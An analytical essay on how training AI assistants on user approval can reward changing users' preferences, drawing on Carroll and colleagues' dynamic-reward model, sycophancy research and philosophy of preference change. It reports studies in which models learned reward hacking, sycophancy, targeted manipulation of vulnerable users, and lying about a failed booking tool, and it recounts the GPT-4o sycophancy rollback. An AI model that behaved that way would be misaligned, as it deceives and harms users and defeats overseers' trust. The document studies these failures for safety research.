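Researchers usually describe this kind of training with a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice written $\langle S, A, T, R \rangle$. $S$ is the set of possible states of the world, and $A$ is the set of actions the system can take. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s, a, s')$ is the reward for that step. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of $H$ steps. $R$ never changes, so using it to represent what Alice wants means assuming that she will want the same things throughout.

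Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process is

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

where $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers anything that affects how she would evaluate the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function becomes $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, so an action can change the person as well as the world. The same burger can be a failure by the standards Alice had at the start and a success by the ones she has later.

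The model puts beliefs and preferences into one variable because $R_\theta$ is whatever the best available method for learning rewards would infer from the person in state $\theta$, and current methods cannot cleanly separate a change of taste from a change of belief or mood. As a result, an assistant that correctly tells a user that a food is bad for her may, in this model, have changed her reward function. Carroll and colleagues would prefer not to count such cases, but they leave excluding them to whoever builds the method.

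To represent what would have happened without the system, the model uses a policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ that always does nothing. Write $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ for the sequence of states the person goes through. A policy $\pi$ influences her if

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

and an objective creates an influence incentive if this holds for every policy that is optimal for it.

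This definition is broad because it requires no plan or intention and covers side effects. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system whose only objective is to act as randomly as possible. If its random actions happen to change people, it has an influence incentive. The do-nothing baseline is awkward to apply to products that always show something. For a news recommender, Carroll and colleagues had to treat ordinary news as "doing nothing", a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

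### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example has one user, Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step the system either shows him some, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or does nothing, which leaves or returns him to his natural state. Bob in his natural state scores the influence at -100. Bob the conspiracy theorist scores it at +100. Suppose that leaving the original Bob alone scores 0, and that the system maximises real-time reward:

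$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

This means that each step counts according to what Bob wants at that step.

Over $H$ steps, influencing Bob scores $100(H-2)$ points, while doing nothing scores 0. Influence therefore scores -100 over one step and 0 over two. There is no influence incentive at two steps, because doing nothing is still among the best policies. Influence scores 100 over three steps and 800 over ten. With three or more steps, the best policy is to convert Bob immediately and keep him converted, although he starts out wanting the opposite.

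One could object that the scores are unfair to the original Bob, because if he thinks becoming a conspiracy theorist would ruin his life, his -100 should grow with the number of years he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own score too, and the model sets no limit on these increases. I think their second example is more troubling for real-time reward because the two versions of the person agree.

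In that example, the person's original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. The changed self scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both prefer that the system do nothing. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the objective still favors influence. This happens because the changed self gives everything higher scores, and the objective adds scores from different selves as if they used the same scale.

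The arithmetic alone cannot show whether influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same mathematical structure, in which an AI personal trainer nudges someone who is tired and would rather be left alone, but who wants the nudges once they have more energy. Many people who object to what happened to Bob would approve of the trainer. Carroll and colleagues also compare eight objectives for systems that can change people, and find that each one either permits questionable influence or is so cautious that following it often means doing nothing.

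### Theorem 1

Bob's case depends on particular numbers, but Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result. It applies when there are finitely many states and actions, nothing happens at random, and the person has just two cognitive states, $\theta_0$ before influence and $\theta_1$ after it. A particular action, available in a state the system can reach, moves her from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, and nothing moves her back. Let $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the average real-time reward per step in the long run from following policy $\pi$, starting from $s$ and $\theta$:

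$$\bar r(\pi, s, \theta) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h} \sum_{t=0}^{h-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Let $s'$ be the state just after the influence, $s_0$ the starting state, and $\Pi_0$ the set of policies that never influence her. Theorem 1 is that if some policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_1) - \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_0) > \epsilon$$

for a positive $\epsilon$, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. In words, if the changed person would on average give even slightly higher scores than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead does best by changing her.

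The proof compares a cost that the system pays once with a gain that it keeps collecting. Suppose an unchanged user would rate an assistant at 5 per step at best, a changed user would rate it at 6, and the change costs 30 points in annoyed ratings along the way. After 30 further steps the system has broken even, and from then on influence is ahead. A bigger cost only delays this. (Bob is not strictly covered, since he recovers when the system does nothing, but the same reasoning applies to him.)

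So the theorem proves that the incentive exists within the mathematical model. But it concerns the best possible policy, which training may never produce.

### Longer and shorter horizons

If long horizons reward systems for changing what users want, developers could train them to maximize only the next step's reward. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether this helps, and Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of the horizon.

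Short training horizons discourage influence in two ways. If some kind of influence takes $N$ steps, a system trained on shorter episodes can never complete it in training, so it cannot learn that the influence is rewarded. A short horizon also leaves less time for the later gains from influence to outweigh the initial loss. The system could convert Bob in a single step, but this was only worth doing when the horizon was at least three steps.

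The remaining effect goes the other way, because a system with a longer horizon can account for later harm that a short-horizon system ignores. In the standard example, a clickbait headline gets a click now, but the user becomes disillusioned and gets less out of whatever the system shows next. A system with a horizon of one step shows clickbait to anyone who still trusts it, while one that plans further ahead shows proper news until the last step of the interaction, when losing the user's trust can no longer affect later results. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same change might let a recommender discover how to make people addicted, which takes longer than getting one click.

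In some cases, influence outscores inaction only at intermediate horizons. In another of their examples, inaction earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by a point each step. After five steps, influence has earned 4 points and inaction 5. After six, influence leads by 10 to 6. It stays ahead through step fifteen, when it leads by 19 to 15, then falls behind by 15 to 16 at step sixteen. A developer who lengthened the horizon from five steps to ten to stop clickbait could accidentally introduce an incentive to influence users.

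### What do raters reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually has a short horizon, in which a rater reads two finished answers and picks one. But because the rater reads the answers before judging them, an answer can affect the judgement it receives. Carroll and colleagues compare this to scoring a whole interaction by the person's final state. They argue that, without special measures, training can teach a model to get its answer picked by any available means, including flattery, an authoritative tone and leaving things out.

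I think sycophancy is good evidence that training can reward an assistant for pleasing users over informing them, but weaker evidence that training rewards changing what users want. When a rater already thinks she is right and gives better marks to answers that say so, the model adapts to her existing view without changing it.

The usual explanation of how training produces sycophancy has two stages. The reward model learns to associate agreement with approval, and the assistant then exploits that association, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models raise their scores without doing what the scores were meant to measure. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the second stage formally, defining sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user's prompt signals. One procedure it considers draws $N$ candidate answers and returns the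 one with the highest reward, so a larger $N$ means stronger optimisation.

Suppose one candidate answer in ten endorses the user's mistake, and the reward model always scores those answers highest. If the assistant generates one answer, the user sees her mistake endorsed 10% of the time. If it generates twenty and shows her the highest-scoring one, that rises to $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. Real reward models are less consistent, but strong optimisation can still greatly amplify even a modest lean towards agreement.

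Raters seem to favor responses that validate the user, but less than people often assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, graded responses in three large sets of human comparisons for how far they validated the user. The share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more validating exceeded the share in which it was less validating by 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers choosing the more helpful answer, by 8.6 on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models, and by 1.5 in a dataset with annotators from five countries. In all three, the two responses most often tied on validation. Much of the preference for validation also came from cases where the user was right.

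When users made invalid claims about moral and interpersonal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while annotators in the five-country dataset leaned against it by 2.3. This is evidence against the claim that human raters simply like flattery, but some groups may still reward it on some questions and under some instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model trained on a dataset full of users who are right could still learn to associate agreement in general with reward.

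The researchers also tested other sources of sycophancy. A developer can have a language model score responses using a written rubric, and a rubric that emphasises empathy or supportiveness may reward agreement. In one experiment, they trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rubrics that emphasised such values and on matching rubrics that suppressed them. After 1,000 steps, the versions trained to emphasise these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than the others. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions. Adding a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models, with no further training. Some sycophancy that seems to come from the reward may therefore come from the information the assistant has about the user.

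### Training on simulated users' feedback

A model can exploit thumbs-up ratings from users more than ratings from strangers, because it can learn about the person rating it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains on these ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was small even by 2024 standards and had already gone through safety training.

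The model talked to simulated users, and a second language model produced their ratings. The researchers used the especially good and bad conversations as training examples, updated the model, and repeated the cycle. They used a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from separate good and bad examples, whereas ordinary training from comparisons needs pairs of answers to the same prompt. There were about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings:

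- In therapy-style chats, users wanted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs, and rewarded support for it. The model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed where the user could not see it, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- Some users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them much more likely to do it.
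- On political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever the user seemed to believe, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The smoking case comes closest to a change in what people want, since the users began undecided. It is a short version of Bob's case. The simulated user who takes the harmful step enjoys it, and a happier user gives better ratings for the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic. The study adds to Theorem 1 by giving evidence that a fairly crude training method can teach a model to influence users in ways that raise its ratings, even when the model starts out behaving well.

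Not everyone rewards bad advice, so in a repeat of the therapy experiment only 2% of users gave ratings that a model could exploit. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or dependent, but the result also held without that hint.

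The remedies helped only partly. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy chats, though it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful often worked better. In the booking setting, this stopped the lying, but the model nudged users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. The manipulative models often scored the same as the originals on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

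These results warrant caution because the researchers deliberately picked settings where they expected problems and used language models to simulate all the users. Conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly over the short version. They attribute this to their method and expect better methods to change it. They may be right, but these experiments did not show the long-horizon effect that the theory predicts.

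Later work has used real users' reactions. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that the 2025 project *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* trained a reward model to predict positive reactions in live traffic. The project reported a gain in live use, but also pressure towards reward hacking, which it had to balance against helpfulness and safety. The newer paper's method predicts several kinds of user behaviour at several time horizons, so that developers can see which one a model is exploiting and penalise it. The live results are better evidence than a simulation that training on user signals encourages reward hacking, but they do not show that the users' preferences changed.

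### The GPT-4o withdrawal

The best-documented failure in a deployed assistant is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which reached a product that the company said had 500 million weekly users. By the Sunday after the rollout, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and it later began restoring the previous version.

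OpenAI blamed the added thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal combined with other changes, including better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

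Before the launch, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but its launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company launched the model because trial users had reacted favourably, and later called this the wrong decision. It then added sycophancy tests and said that such problems could block future launches.

This episode resembles clickbait more than Bob's case. People liked the answers in the short term, and the drawbacks were easier to see later. OpenAI said that it had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. That sounds like a reason to use a longer horizon, but a longer horizon would bring the risks that Theorem 1 describes. The episode is limited evidence about preferences because the explanation is OpenAI's own, and the company published no experiment isolating the cause. The update was also live for only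 a few days, and OpenAI's account includes no measurement of what users wanted before and after.

### If training only scores short exchanges

A sceptic can accept the theorem, the simulations and the GPT-4o story and still doubt that training rewards assistants for changing people over months. Most training scores a single answer or a short exchange, often with a paid rater who will never use the model again. If a reply in March makes the woman in the six-month example slightly less likely to call her friend in July, no rater sees that effect, so training doesn't reward the reply for it. Williams and colleagues themselves wrote in 2024 that current techniques maximise only short-term outcomes. They also acknowledge that a model usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

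One reply is that tricks which work on raters in general will probably work on many users too. Williams and colleagues point to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people judging their answers. An assistant that learned from raters to sound more certain than it should will sound that way every day for six months, and its users may come to rely on it without the assistant planning this. This reply seems right, but so does part of the objection, because training rewarded the confident tone and the change in the user was a by-product.

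The more direct reply is that training can reward long-term effects even when it appears to score only short-term ones. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by its effect on how long the user would watch in that session. Such a system considers one recommendation at a time, but its score already depends on what the user does afterwards. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company repeatedly deploys such a system, records the results and retrains it, the system should in simple conditions approach the policy that a long-term planner would choose. The same could happen to an assistant whose developer rewards answers after which people come back the next day. The March reply would then get some credit for later visits, even if nobody scored a conversation longer than a few turns.

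For assistants, this has been argued but not observed, since Nie and colleagues measured engagement rather than what users wanted. Even for recommenders, which have used long-term measures for years, Carroll and colleagues consider it an open question whether real systems have learned to influence users in harmful ways over the long term. The sceptic is probably right about an assistant that learns only from raters' judgements of single answers. The objection becomes weaker as developers give more weight to return visits and to whole conversations with the same user, because those scores depend on what the user has come to want.

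## Can the user's own approval show that a change was legitimate?

If training leaves it unclear whether an assistant served a user's preferences or changed them, the user's own approval may not settle the question. The woman in the six-month example is an adult who, in July, is content with how she now makes decisions, and it is hard to see who would be better placed to judge. But the same six months may have produced both the new preference and her contentment with it.

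Writers on nudges ran into the same problem. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made nudging popular, proposed that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2024) treats people's own judgements as a good but imperfect test of whether a nudge has improved their welfare, and asks whether to use their judgements from before or after the nudge.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes a version of this test that relies on approval after the nudge. It considers whether the person would then be glad that someone nudged her, if she had all the relevant evidence, plenty of time and made no errors of reasoning. Being glad of the choice itself isn't enough, because some people would rather make their own mistakes. Nobody can put a real person in this position, so whoever does the nudging has to guess her answer, and the guess depends on disputed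 ideas about what counts as an error. For example, a worker might refuse to raise his pension contribution from £140 to £200 a month because he cares little about his life at seventy. Some theorists would correct for that attitude when working out his answer, and others would leave it alone.

### Gladness that the influence produced

Pettigrew's main example is a man who prefers to stay child-free. The government nudges him to adopt, and he bonds with the child and comes to prefer being a parent. He is sincerely glad of the nudge, so it passes the test. Yet the government steered him towards something he didn't want, knowing that this would change what he wanted.

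Later approval can be a poor guide to whether a change was legitimate even when nobody was manipulated. Pettigrew adapts a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, who studied the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it". Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she doesn't wait, she will be glad she didn't, because she will love the child she has and won't wish for a different one, but that is still a bad reason not to wait.

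For a similar reason, the woman's contentment in July is weak evidence that the change was legitimate. She would probably be content whether the assistant had helped her find better advice or slowly accustomed her to worse advice. Regret would be much more informative, because it would have appeared despite a process that tends to produce approval. Asking users afterwards whether they approve is therefore more useful for ruling out changes than for confirming that they were legitimate.

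Requiring approval both before and after the change would rule out the nudge to adopt, since the man objected beforehand. Pettigrew argues that this simple test still fails in other cases. His proposal, as Carroll and colleagues summarise it, still asks the person both times, but her answers must also give some weight to what she values at other times. It is unclear who should set the weights, and an assistant that can change her values could presumably change the weights too.

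### How she came to want it

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, meaning that the person's wants have shifted to fit what she can get, through a process she neither chose nor noticed. He contrasted it with deliberately training oneself to want what is available, and with learning from experience. One way to tell adaptation from learning is to see whether the old preference returns when the old option becomes available again.

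In the six-month example, the woman's friend is asleep at midnight. If she would call the friend whenever the friend was awake, her preference for the assistant is probably adaptive. If she would still ask the assistant about her colleague because its advice on such things had turned out better, she has learned something. But the account fits her case only partly, because she gained an option, while the fox lost one. Adaptive preferences also aren't always bad, as when someone who can no longer run comes to love swimming.

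Harry Frankfurt asked whether a person endorses her own desires. A first-order desire is for something, such as a drug, and a second-order desire is about which desires to have or act on. An unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes he didn't act on his craving, whereas a willing addict is happy to act on it. On this account, the woman's preference is her own if she wants to be someone who asks the assistant first, but not if she regrets it each time she does.

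But the assistant may also have influenced the user's second-order desire. Frankfurt held that if a person identifies with what moves her, the causes of that identification make no difference to whether she acts freely. This is a defensible view of freedom and responsibility, but it can't distinguish a user who endorses her reliance on the assistant after thinking about it from one who endorses it because of months of flattery.

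John Christman's answer was to look at how the desire developed. In his account of autonomy from the early 1990s, a desire is a person's own if they did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended. Their reflection must also be reasonably rational, free of self-deception, and free of influences that impair their ability to reflect. By this test, a willing addict's desire is not his own if his dealer got him hooked while he was too ill to think. Applying the test to the woman means going through the six months in detail and asking whether she would have resisted at any point.

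Her chat history can't fully settle that, since it doesn't show what the developer rewarded. In *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and colleagues draw a similar condition from the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to subliminal influence because it leaves people with preferences whose origin they cannot correctly understand. By that standard, her approval in July is weak evidence that the change was legitimate until someone tells her how the product works.

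### Changes that nobody can judge beforehand

Relying on what she thought in January, before the assistant had influenced her, can fail too. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why. Some experiences change what people care about and also teach them what something is like, which they could not have learned any other way. Paul's examples include becoming a parent and, more fancifully, becoming a vampire. Before such an experience, a person can't properly compare life with it and life without it, because she doesn't know what life with it would be like for her. Paul suggests choosing based on whether she wants to discover who she would become.

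Six months with an assistant is probably not transformative in this strong sense. In January the woman could have talked to people who had used one for a year, and each new kind of question resembled the last. Her problem was that she never faced a moment of decision. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called this drifting, where someone makes a series of small choices and sees only in retrospect that the choices added up to a big one. People can't consent to a drift before it starts unless someone tells them where it tends to lead.

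Agnes Callard describes a slower and more active kind of change in *Aspiration* (2018). A student who signs up for a music class may not yet love classical music, but she suspects it is worth loving. She listens, gets bored, tries again, and gradually comes to value it. Callard calls the student's early reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value she can't yet fully grasp. The book argues that aspiration is a rational way to come to value something. Carroll and colleagues attribute nearly the opposite view to Callard when they list her among those who see no rational basis for choices that change the self.

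This separates two changes in the six-month example. Suppose the woman asked for drafts without apologies because she vaguely felt she should stand up for herself, and kept working at it until she no longer wanted to apologise. That would be aspiration, and the assistant would have helped. Her habit of turning to the assistant before her friend is different, because she never tried to develop that habit. It could still be a good change, but she can't claim it as an achievement in the same way.

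Nora Ammann applies such ideas to AI. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that people's values can change, that only some of these changes are legitimate, and that AI systems increasingly affect which ones happen. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a related series of posts, concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann judges legitimacy by the process rather than the resulting value, looking at how far the person directed the change and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it on the way. By this standard, it is legitimate to come to love jazz through weeks of attentive listening, but not through a cult's drugs and pressure. A person who picks it up from a recommender's stream of jazz videos falls somewhere between, and the woman probably does too.

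Ammann accepts that this rules out some good outcomes. A button that made everyone peaceful would be illegitimate if nobody could back out.

### Eight answers to "whose judgement counts?"

A developer training an assistant on a user's approval has to decide which version of the user gives that approval. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for making this choice within their dynamic-reward model. In the table, $R_\theta(t)$ is the score that a user in state $\theta$ would give step $t$. The user's state is $\theta_0$ at the start, $\theta_t$ at step $t$ and $\theta_H$ at the end. $V_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total score that a user in state $\theta$ would give policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing.

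| Whose judgement counts | What the assistant maximises | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Current self | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | It rewards turning her into someone who gives higher scores. |
| Final self | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$ | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so even one step can be enough to make manipulation pay. |
| Initial self | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | It can lock her into old preferences, or make her miserable for their sake. |
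| Natural drift: the selves she would have had without the assistant | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(t)$ | It gives up on helping her to develop better preferences than she would have had anyway, and can still reward unwanted influence. |
| Current self, constrained | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, using only policies under which her states evolve as they would under $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ | It often leaves nothing to do. |
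| Current self, short-sighted | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$ for the next step only | It rewards clickbait and makes the assistant less capable. |
| Privileged self $\theta^*$ | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ | Somebody has to decide which self is the right one. |
| Unanimous improvement over doing nothing | A policy with $V_\theta(\pi) \geq V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$ for every $\theta$, where no other such policy is better for one self and worse for none | One dissenting self can veto any help. |

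Carroll and colleagues try the rules on five small examples and give their own rough verdicts. Only the constrained rule and the unanimity rule never lead to behaviour that they consider clearly undesirable. This is because the assistant leaves the person alone in all five examples under the constrained rule, and in four under the unanimity rule. In the fifth, a man drinks less water than he means to, and the unanimity rule allows the assistant to make him anxious about dehydration so that he drinks more, which Carroll and colleagues find hard to assess.

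The privileged rule looks attractive because it could use the person's judgement when she is informed and calm. But Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out a problem with Thaler and Sunstein's similar standard of "purified" preferences. Behavioural economics has found that people have no stable ranking of their options, so there may be no underlying ranking to purify.

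Any single formula that uses only these scores also treats Bob's case and the AI personal trainer's the same, so anyone who judges the two differently must be relying on something else, such as how the change came about.

### The would-be poet

A case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), as adapted by Carroll and colleagues, best shows how the rules differ. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could get him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will hate it and score every step at -10.

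Suppose there are ten steps, each scored by how Derek is living when it begins. Suppose also that the ambitious Derek scores a step as a poet at +10, that both Dereks score a step without poetry at 0, and that he regains his old life and ambition whenever the assistant stops pushing. If it pushes throughout, he spends nine steps as a poet. By his initial standards, those steps total 90 points, compared with 0 if the assistant leaves him alone, so it pushes him under the initial-self rule. The same steps total -90 by the standards he holds while living them, so under the current-self rule the assistant leaves him alone.

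The natural-drift rule also has the assistant push, because Derek would have stayed ambitious without the assistant's influence. The unanimity rule forbids pushing, because the unhappy Derek would rather the assistant did nothing.

The final-self rule gives the strangest result. The assistant pushes for nine steps and stops at the tenth, so that Derek finishes with his old ambition and rates the nine steps of poetry at 90 points. If it had pushed at the tenth step too, the unhappy Derek would have rated the same nine steps at -90. Users' later approval can depend on when they are asked, and an assistant that controls the timing can exploit that. A company that surveyed users just after a comforting conversation would have a milder version of the same problem.

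One could defend pushing Derek, since he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and people respect such ambitions in artists. But the initial-self rule would give the assistant no reason to stop even if he begged it to, which is hard to describe as respecting him.

### How serving old preferences locks people in

Carroll and colleagues use "lock-in" for cases where a system unnaturally keeps a person in one state. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his preferences, the initial-self rule rewards it for keeping him one. If he recovers anyway, the rule rewards it for converting him back, even though he now objects. A therapy chatbot trained on what a patient wanted at the start could similarly encourage the unhealthy thoughts he endorsed at that time.

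Lock-in can also stop new preferences from forming. In one example, a robot and a person cook together in a video game. The player at first enjoys delivering soups but not fetching onions, but doing any task makes him like it more. A robot serving his initial preferences would do best to stop him from putting even one onion in a pot, since he might come to like it.

The natural remedy is to update the assistant's picture of the user. In the model of *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), stronger anchoring to people's past preferences lowered the population's overall welfare, and faster updating might offset part of the loss. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining may not free someone who is already locked in, because he may ask to stay as he is. Very fast updating also brings back the weakness of the current-self rule, because the assistant adopts whatever preferences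 it has just helped to create. If the assistant had kept the woman's January profile, it would have treated her as someone who needed help only with emails. Because it updates constantly, it treats her July preference for its advice as a fact about her and serves it.

### Asking people how they want to change

The scores in these rules measure what people think of outcomes and actions, but people also care about what causes their preferences to change. Franklin and colleagues call this a preference-change preference. Someone might be happy for evidence to change her political views but not for repetition to change them, even if she would end up with the same views either way.

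People can have preferences about which preferences to have. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them. A recommender that never shifted his tastes would fail him. He might welcome a run of good recipes but object to covert mushroom advertising, and an assistant could tell these apart only by learning what he thinks about both the change and the method used to bring it about.

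They suggest two ways to find out. A system could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a person's preferences, as film ratings warn viewers in advance. It could also show her the preferences it has inferred, with examples from her history, and let her say whether they reflect who she is or are an anomaly. ChatGPT's memory summary already allows some of this, though it shows what the system has recorded and not how using it might change her. An assistant might usefully have asked in January, "If you start bringing me questions you'd normally take to friends, do you want me to point that out?"

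One objection is that a system could change these higher-level preferences too and then properly obtain consent. Ashton and Franklin concede this and say that nobody knows how easy it would be. Appealing to a still higher level repeats the problem. Carroll and colleagues summarise a partial reply from the economist David George, which is that most changes affect only first-order preferences, and even when second-order preferences change too, a person can still judge the change as long as the two don't change in step. If in July the woman prefers the assistant but still wishes she were someone who called her friends, her own standard counts against the change, but if she has lost that wish too, the test fails.

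Another difficulty is that asking people what they want can change what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form a preference on the spot, and that their answer varies with whether they choose, rate or price the options. Making a choice can also lead people to like what they chose, especially when their preference was weak or uncertain. Few users will have firm views about being influenced by software, so an assistant's question may create the view it records. This is a reason to have someone other than the assistant write the question, and to ask it in more than one way.

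Ashton and Franklin's first method also requires the system to predict how its output will change a particular person. No one can predict that for a single answer about a difficult colleague. Asking users about kinds of influence, such as flattery or reminders to return, is much more realistic.

### Consent, approval and the chance to reverse

No single test in this section is enough to show that a change was legitimate. Afterwards, a user's failure to approve is more informative than her approval. When she consents beforehand, the assistant hasn't yet influenced her, but she may not know what she is agreeing to. Being able to reverse the change lets her correct a mistake she couldn't have foreseen, but only if she still sees it as a mistake.

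Prior consent, later approval and a way out work better together than alone, because each can catch errors that the others miss. The man the government nudged to adopt would approve afterwards, but he never consented. Derek gives something like consent beforehand but withdraws it once he knows what a poet's life is like, so he needs a way out. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) combines similar conditions when it distinguishes satisfying an induced preference from flourishing through a commitment that is informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. It also warns that an AI delegate can follow a person's stated objective while narrowing her ability to revise it.

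Consenting in advance can conflict with being able to reverse the decision later. Alice asked her assistant to refuse any later request for fast food. Letting her cancel that instruction as soon as she is hungry would defeat its purpose, but never letting her cancel it would leave her unable to change her mind. Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *The citizen choice architect*, note that many countries don't let people make binding agreements with their future selves, for example to ban themselves from casinos. A delay seems a reasonable compromise. The assistant could refuse tonight, remind Alice why she asked it to, and cancel the instruction tomorrow if she still wants to.

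Requiring all three would rule out some good influence, including influence that changes people in ways they could not have understood beforehand. That is easier to accept as a limit on an assistant than as a limit on people's own choices. The woman needs nobody's permission to change her life in ways her January self would have found baffling, but an assistant that steers her toward those changes for its developer's reasons needs more justification.

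The three tests can also fail together. If months of use have changed both what she wants and what she wants to want, she will approve of the change in July and have no wish to go back. Only consent given in January would be independent of the influence, so it matters that someone asks her early and in terms she can understand, which nobody did in the example.

She can still run a version of Elster's test if her friend will still take her calls. She could stop using the assistant for personal questions for a month, call her friend at reasonable hours, and then compare. If she goes back to the assistant for work questions because its advice was better, and she can say how, that is fairly good evidence that she learned something. If she realizes she had been missing her friend without noticing, her approval in July was weaker evidence than it seemed. A strong urge to return would show little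 by itself, since people miss bad habits as well as good advisers.

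## Does the designers' control of the objective make the exchange one-sided?

The woman in the six-month example can test her preference by giving up the assistant for a month, but that is an experiment on one person with no comparison group. The developer can give two versions of the assistant to two large groups and keep the version whose users come back more often. For many critics, this difference is the main reason not to call the exchange mutual learning. Both sides change, as the coevolution account holds, but the developer chooses the goal that the assistant's changes serve.

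The complaint is easier to assess in parts, because the developer has a much bigger advantage in some than in others. The table separates the developer from the model, which has no more control over the objective than the user does.

| | Developer | Model | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | Chooses the reward, writes the annotators' guidelines, picks the version to release | Learns whatever training rewards | Gives instructions and ratings, but can't change the reward |
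| Seeing the data | Can see patterns across all users | Has its training and the current context | Sees her own chats and a summary of stored notes, and knows her life outside the app |
| Running experiments | Can assign versions at random to large groups | Runs none of its own | Can try things out on herself |
| Changing the terms | Can replace the model, the price or the advertising policy | Has no say | Can accept, complain or leave |
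| Leaving | Can drop any one user, but needs users as a group | Cannot leave | Can leave at any time, at a cost that depends on her alternatives |

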